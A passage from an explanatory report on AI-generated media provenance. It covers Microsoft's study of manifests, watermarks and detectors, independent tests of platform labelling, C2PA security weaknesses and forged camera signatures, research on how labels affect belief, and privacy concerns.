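Software that looks for signs of AI generation is still useful because many fakes will never have a manifest or watermark, especially those from open-source models. The team speculated, based on its analyses so far, that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators if nobody had tried to fool the detectors. It also cited tests by Shilin Yan and colleagues, who found that off-the-shelf image detectors had precision below 70% on difficult sets of images.

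These two figures measure different things, although The Decoder reported both as accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all files that a detector classifies correctly. Precision is the share of the files it flags as AI-generated that are in fact AI-generated. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are AI-generated, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of those and 95% of the real images. It will catch 95 of the AI-generated images but also flag 495 real ones, so its precision will be about 16%.

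Attackers can also learn to fool detectors. In Microsoft's experiments, one kind of attack succeeded 41% of the time, but 2% after the team trained the detector on examples of such attacks. This result gives less assurance about new kinds of attack. Young and colleagues recommend giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and hiding the confidence scores, which attackers could use to improve their fakes. They also warn that a better detector can do more damage when it fails, because people trust it more.

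### Recommendations and the marking laws

The team mainly advises companies that run AI generators to attach a manifest and add a watermark that can be used to recover the manifest. It recommends that public checking tools show only high-confidence results or clearly mark weaker ones, and that investigators have access to the rest. Social platforms should preserve manifests and let users download them. The team also wants C2PA to test its standard against attacks and study how people understand the labels.

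Showing fewer results should prevent some false conclusions, but it gives people no help with most of what they see. If labels become common, people may also distrust genuine pictures that lack them. The team recognises this risk and suggests that tools might eventually need to display a notice when they can't establish a file's origin.

Young and colleagues are more critical of the laws. California requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. They object that novices can easily remove visible labels and experts can remove even the best imperceptible watermarks. They point to Fahad Shamshad and colleagues, who won a 2024 watermark-removal contest with a method that removed almost all the marks and barely affected the images. Young and colleagues want lawmakers to raise requirements gradually as the technology improves.

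The technical point is sound, but the law already makes an exception for what isn't feasible. Microsoft also has to comply with these rules, so it has an interest in keeping them modest. Its objection to the rules for platforms is stronger. If platforms must display provenance data in any widely adopted format, they could end up showing ordinary metadata, such as the date on a photograph, which anyone can change.

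Microsoft's team considered 14 risks, including blackmail, phishing and disinformation, and expected little benefit from provenance, watermarks or fingerprints for some of them. The team did not identify which ones.

### Reactions and Microsoft's actions since

Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at UC Berkeley who had no part in the study, told MIT Technology Review that deceiving the public would become "significantly harder" if the whole industry adopted the framework, according to The Decoder. He did not think it would solve the problem, and expected skilled individuals and governments to find ways around it.

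MIT Technology Review also asked Horvitz whether Microsoft would follow the recommendations on its own platforms, and he did not commit the company to it. A written statement said that product groups had taken part in the study and that development teams would act on its findings. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a blog post accompanying the study, had said that work was "already underway across our products", but did not name any of them.

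Paint offers the best evidence that Microsoft has acted on the study, because it pairs a manifest with a watermark, which is close to what the study recommends. Li also found that Paint lets users save these images only in formats that can keep the manifest. But Li could not see whether Microsoft stores a copy of the manifest, which a checker would need to recover it through the watermark. Paint also adds the watermark on the user's computer. The study had warned that attackers could more easily work out the method there, and Li's findings support that warning.

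The markers in Microsoft 365 follow the idea of combining several methods, but Microsoft links them to the EU's rules and does not mention the study. Microsoft also doesn't describe a way to recover a lost manifest from the text watermark. The study left text out of its main analysis because checks on text are less reliable.

Microsoft's research division has continued other work on provenance. *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* (2026) describes a prototype that would let people sign media without revealing who they are, which could protect someone documenting abuses. *Project Provenance* includes research into how people understand labels, which Microsoft had called for in its study. It also offers two emblems that anyone can download, one for work made entirely by people and one for work made with AI. Microsoft describes no check on who uses them, although it had warned in the study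 that visible marks without a signed record are easy to forge.

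## Independent tests of platforms, cameras and the standard, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, journalists and academics began measuring some of the everyday failure rates missing from Microsoft's study by posting AI-generated files on social platforms and counting how many were labeled. Meanwhile, security researchers tested how far people can rely on a checking tool when it reports a valid record.

### Labels on social platforms

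In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported the results of a test in which it posted AI-generated images and videos 516 times over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, about 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns and which had introduced its "Cr" icon more than a year earlier, labelled a smaller share and did not respond to requests for comment. Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal use.

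Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn now tied with Pinterest for first place, at 67%. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised every file from Google and OpenAI, which put the AI label in a signed manifest, but missed every file from Meta, which writes it in ordinary metadata. Instagram appeared to do the opposite, reading the ordinary metadata and ignoring the manifest. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its files in the test had no Content Credentials.

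Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of generators in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September they used ten popular AI tools, none of them Microsoft's, to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted these from an empty account on four platforms and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
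|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Two of the 17 files, both from the generator Luma, had a visible watermark but no signal that software could read. Leaving them out raises the overall rate only slightly, to 34 of 52, or 65%. The two tests used different files, so the table is a poor guide to trends. Instagram may have started reading signals that it ignored in March, or the newer files may have carried signals it could already read. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but did not label an OpenAI video in September, even though the file had a manifest, ordinary metadata and a SynthID watermark.

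The researchers also downloaded their posts where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, but OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still find some. This supports Microsoft's advice to pair a manifest with a watermark. It also means that when someone saves a labelled video and posts it elsewhere, the new copy will often have no manifest.

These uploads were an easy test, since nobody had tried to hide where the files came from. To test real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 of them and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 found with search terms such as "flood" and "war", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which (33%) had a platform's AI label. That is a small number of cases, and the researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

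Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reports that Android users of Google Messages can now press and hold a picture, tap "Info" and read any Content Credentials it has. This helps people who already doubt a picture, but few others will look.

### Weaknesses in the standard

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues studied version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several checking tools and the Conformance Program. Most of the eleven researchers were at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one was at the US National Security Agency. Their work included a formal analysis, in which researchers model a protocol mathematically and search for ways an attacker could mislead the parties. They concluded that C2PA does not yet meet its own security goals and that nobody should rely on it for journalism,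 legal evidence or financial disclosures.

The researchers interpret C2PA as making two security promises, that a checking tool should detect tampering with the record and that it should detect changes to the protected parts of the file. They added three goals they consider essential: the signer and the checker should agree on the time of signing, different checkers should reach the same verdict, and the protection should cover the whole file.

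Their most serious objection is about stolen or misused keys. The issuer of a certificate can revoke it, much as a bank cancels a card, but C2PA does not require verification tools to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A forger can therefore keep using a stolen key after the theft is known.

C2PA left the check for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, because the only method it allows, asking about one certificate at a time, can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have tools download a complete list of revoked certificates, which reveals much less, but the standard forbids such lists. C2PA's security guidance relies on trusted time-stamps to keep both signing and revocation correct. That defence is weak if the researchers are right in their second objection, that someone can replace a time-stamp without the checking tools detecting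 it.

The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. This did not violate C2PA's guarantees, because the standard lets a camera leave some data unprotected so that people can remove it later. But a reader who sees a location next to a valid signature will naturally assume that the signature covers it. The researchers suggest using additional signatures so that people could remove the data but not forge it.

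In a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State, an image that passed the checks in January 2025 failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for longer than that, 22 months.

The hashes and signatures withstood the tests. The weaknesses are in the rules around them, which C2PA can change. Google adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of the standard, but the researchers say version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. They still call C2PA a promising idea. Their criticism of the Conformance Program may be harder to address, because independent technical reviews of every product would cost far more than relying on companies' own reports, as the program does now.

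### Forged camera signatures

Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6III could sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. More than six months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked, so a person who tried both could not have told which was right.

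Phones have a different weakness. Lynch and Hanna (2025) report in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel Camera app holds the highest security level in the Conformance Program, which only Android apps could reach at the time. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that a standard checking tool presented as an unedited photograph from that app. He explains in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) that the signing key never left the phone's security chip. Someone who gains full control of the phone can have the chip sign a file that did not come from the camera, and the phone cannot reliably report that it is compromised.

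Buchanan's result shows that some attacks defeat the protection that earned phones a higher rating than PCs in Microsoft's study. He argues that software updates can close some of the gaps but mostly cannot fix hardware weaknesses in phones already sold.

Buchanan says he told the companies concerned at least 90 days before he published. He also posted a synthetic video on YouTube, and YouTube displayed the notice "captured with a camera" with it. Google appears to have removed the notice from that one video on the day his article came out, and he replaced the video with another.

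A watermark might expose some forgeries of this kind, if the generator added one and the checking tool looks for it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) deals with files in which a valid manifest and a watermark indicate different origins. The procedure in Microsoft's study would not detect this contradiction.

### What labels do to belief

Even an accurate label is of little use if people ignore or misread it. Most experiments have tested labels that mark content as AI-generated, and many used text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), researchers gave an article to a random sample of UK adults and told half of them that AI had generated it. That half judged the article less accurate, but the label otherwise had limited effects.

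Lowering readers' trust is an improvement only if they lose trust in false content. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain AI label with a sidebar showing how much of a text the system could verify. With the plain label, readers gave fabricated passages an average trust score of 5.04 and accurate ones 6.70. With the sidebar, the scores were 3.93 and 8.08, which widened the gap from 1.66 points to 4.15. The result favours detailed displays over a single warning. It doesn't show that Content Credentials would do as well, because they record a file's history and don't verify whether its content is true.

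The evidence on pictures is more mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews an experiment by Gamage and colleagues with ten label designs. All ten led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but trust in the label varied by design, and none changed how people engaged with the posts. The same review describes a study in which labels generally reduced belief in AI-generated images, but which could not test how labels affect harmless AI images or false posts that use real photographs.

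When only some items have a warning, people tend to find the unlabelled ones more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this happens even after researchers explain the labelling policy. It also describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some to AI. The attribution reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing.

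A social media feed mixes labelled and unlabelled content. If platforms label a third of the deepfakes on a subject, the implied truth effect could make the other two thirds more convincing than if none were labelled. The evidence for the effect comes largely from warnings on disputed claims, so its size for AI labels is uncertain. But it is a reason to treat patchy labelling as a possible harm as well as a missed opportunity.

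### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. The liar only has to raise doubt, and whoever published the recording then has to show that it is real.

People were claiming that real footage was false before today's image generators existed. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that his human rights group, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy filming about fifteen years ago, after such claims about footage from Syria and elsewhere. The group asked phone makers to put these tools in every camera. Apple announced its own version, which signs the image data at the moment of capture, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026.

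Detection errors make it easier to deny that a real image is authentic. In October 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector for SynthID watermarks had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. A politician who wanted to disown an embarrassing photograph could have cited such a result in good faith. Google updated the detector after the investigation. People whose real pictures receive an AI label also have few ways to object. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found an appeal process for these labels on only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo.

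A record signed at capture can rebut a false denial, if the camera made one and the signature is sound. Buchanan's forgeries may do the most damage here, because a liar can now correctly point out that someone has faked a camera's signature before.

### Privacy and exclusion

The people who most need to prove that their footage is real may also be in danger if it identifies them. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA, as her distributors require, and gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters, but the provenance data could reveal who she is.

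C2PA says that adoption should be voluntary and that the standard should respect privacy and human rights. Its rules keep personal identity out of the core record and let an editor remove sensitive details. These safeguards help, but the filmmaker's choice was hardly voluntary if refusing would have cost her the distribution deal. She also can remove only the details she knows are in the file.

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, has examined C2PA's records as a new source of data that others can store and use, including in repositories outside the file. Microsoft's study favoured stored copies as a backup, but they are a drawback for someone trying to stay anonymous, because deleting the manifest from the file does not delete the stored copy. The identifier that Paint hides in its images raises a similar concern.

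One objection is that signed media could become the norm before most people can produce it, which would exclude them. Genuine footage from a witness with an old phone would then look suspicious because it had no provenance record. Small newsrooms face a similar problem. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, raised the issue of including poorer countries at the IGF (2025), a United Nations forum on internet policy. Speakers from Ukraine's public broadcaster and The Chanzo, a Tanzanian news outlet, took part.

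### The case for signing genuine media

Defenders of the standard can accept most of these findings. Quinn (2025), in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates*, argues that proving what is real is easier than detecting what is fake, which was also the reasoning behind AMP. A publisher can sign its own work without cooperation from forgers. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) similarly argues for concentrating on news, election information, official announcements and evidence, even if most of the internet remains unsigned.

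The BBC had no such proof in April 2022, when a fake news report with its logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a railway station that had killed 57 people. "The only thing we could do was tweet denials," Laura Ellis of the BBC told IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation. Credentials would not have stopped anyone from making or sharing the video, but the missing signature would have been a reason for doubt if the BBC had signed all its reports and audiences had known to look for signatures. Both conditions take years to establish.

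Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, has begun to put a "cr" mark on photographs on its website during the war, and plans to add audio and video. The BBC announced the launch in July 2026, according to CEETV. The signature uses an identity certificate alongside the C2PA one to name Suspilne as the publisher. This brings back the publisher's signature, which had been central to AMP.

The project avoids several of the problems found in the tests. Suspilne controls the website, so no social platform can strip the manifest before readers there see it. Suspilne also has a reputation to lose, so readers do not have to rely on a camera's signature alone. But the project needed outside help, which supports the objection about cost. A grant from BBC Media Action paid for two cameras and digital services, and a certificate company supplied the certificates for free.

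Larger broadcasters are further from adopting the standard, because all the software between the camera and the viewer must preserve the record. After an October meeting of broadcasters in Tokyo, Kodera (2026) reported on the Japanese news site ITmedia that Adobe Premiere supports the standard but specialised news-editing software does not.

Governments also want to prove which messages are theirs. On 6 October 2026 the UK's Government Communications announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content, to run over the following weeks. It says the public, journalists and fact-checkers can check a file with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect. Few members of the public are likely to do so, but a journalist who receives a supposed government video during an emergency has good reason to. Inspect went on accepting the Nikon signature, however, so if someone stole a government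 signing key, forgeries might still pass its check after the certificate was revoked.
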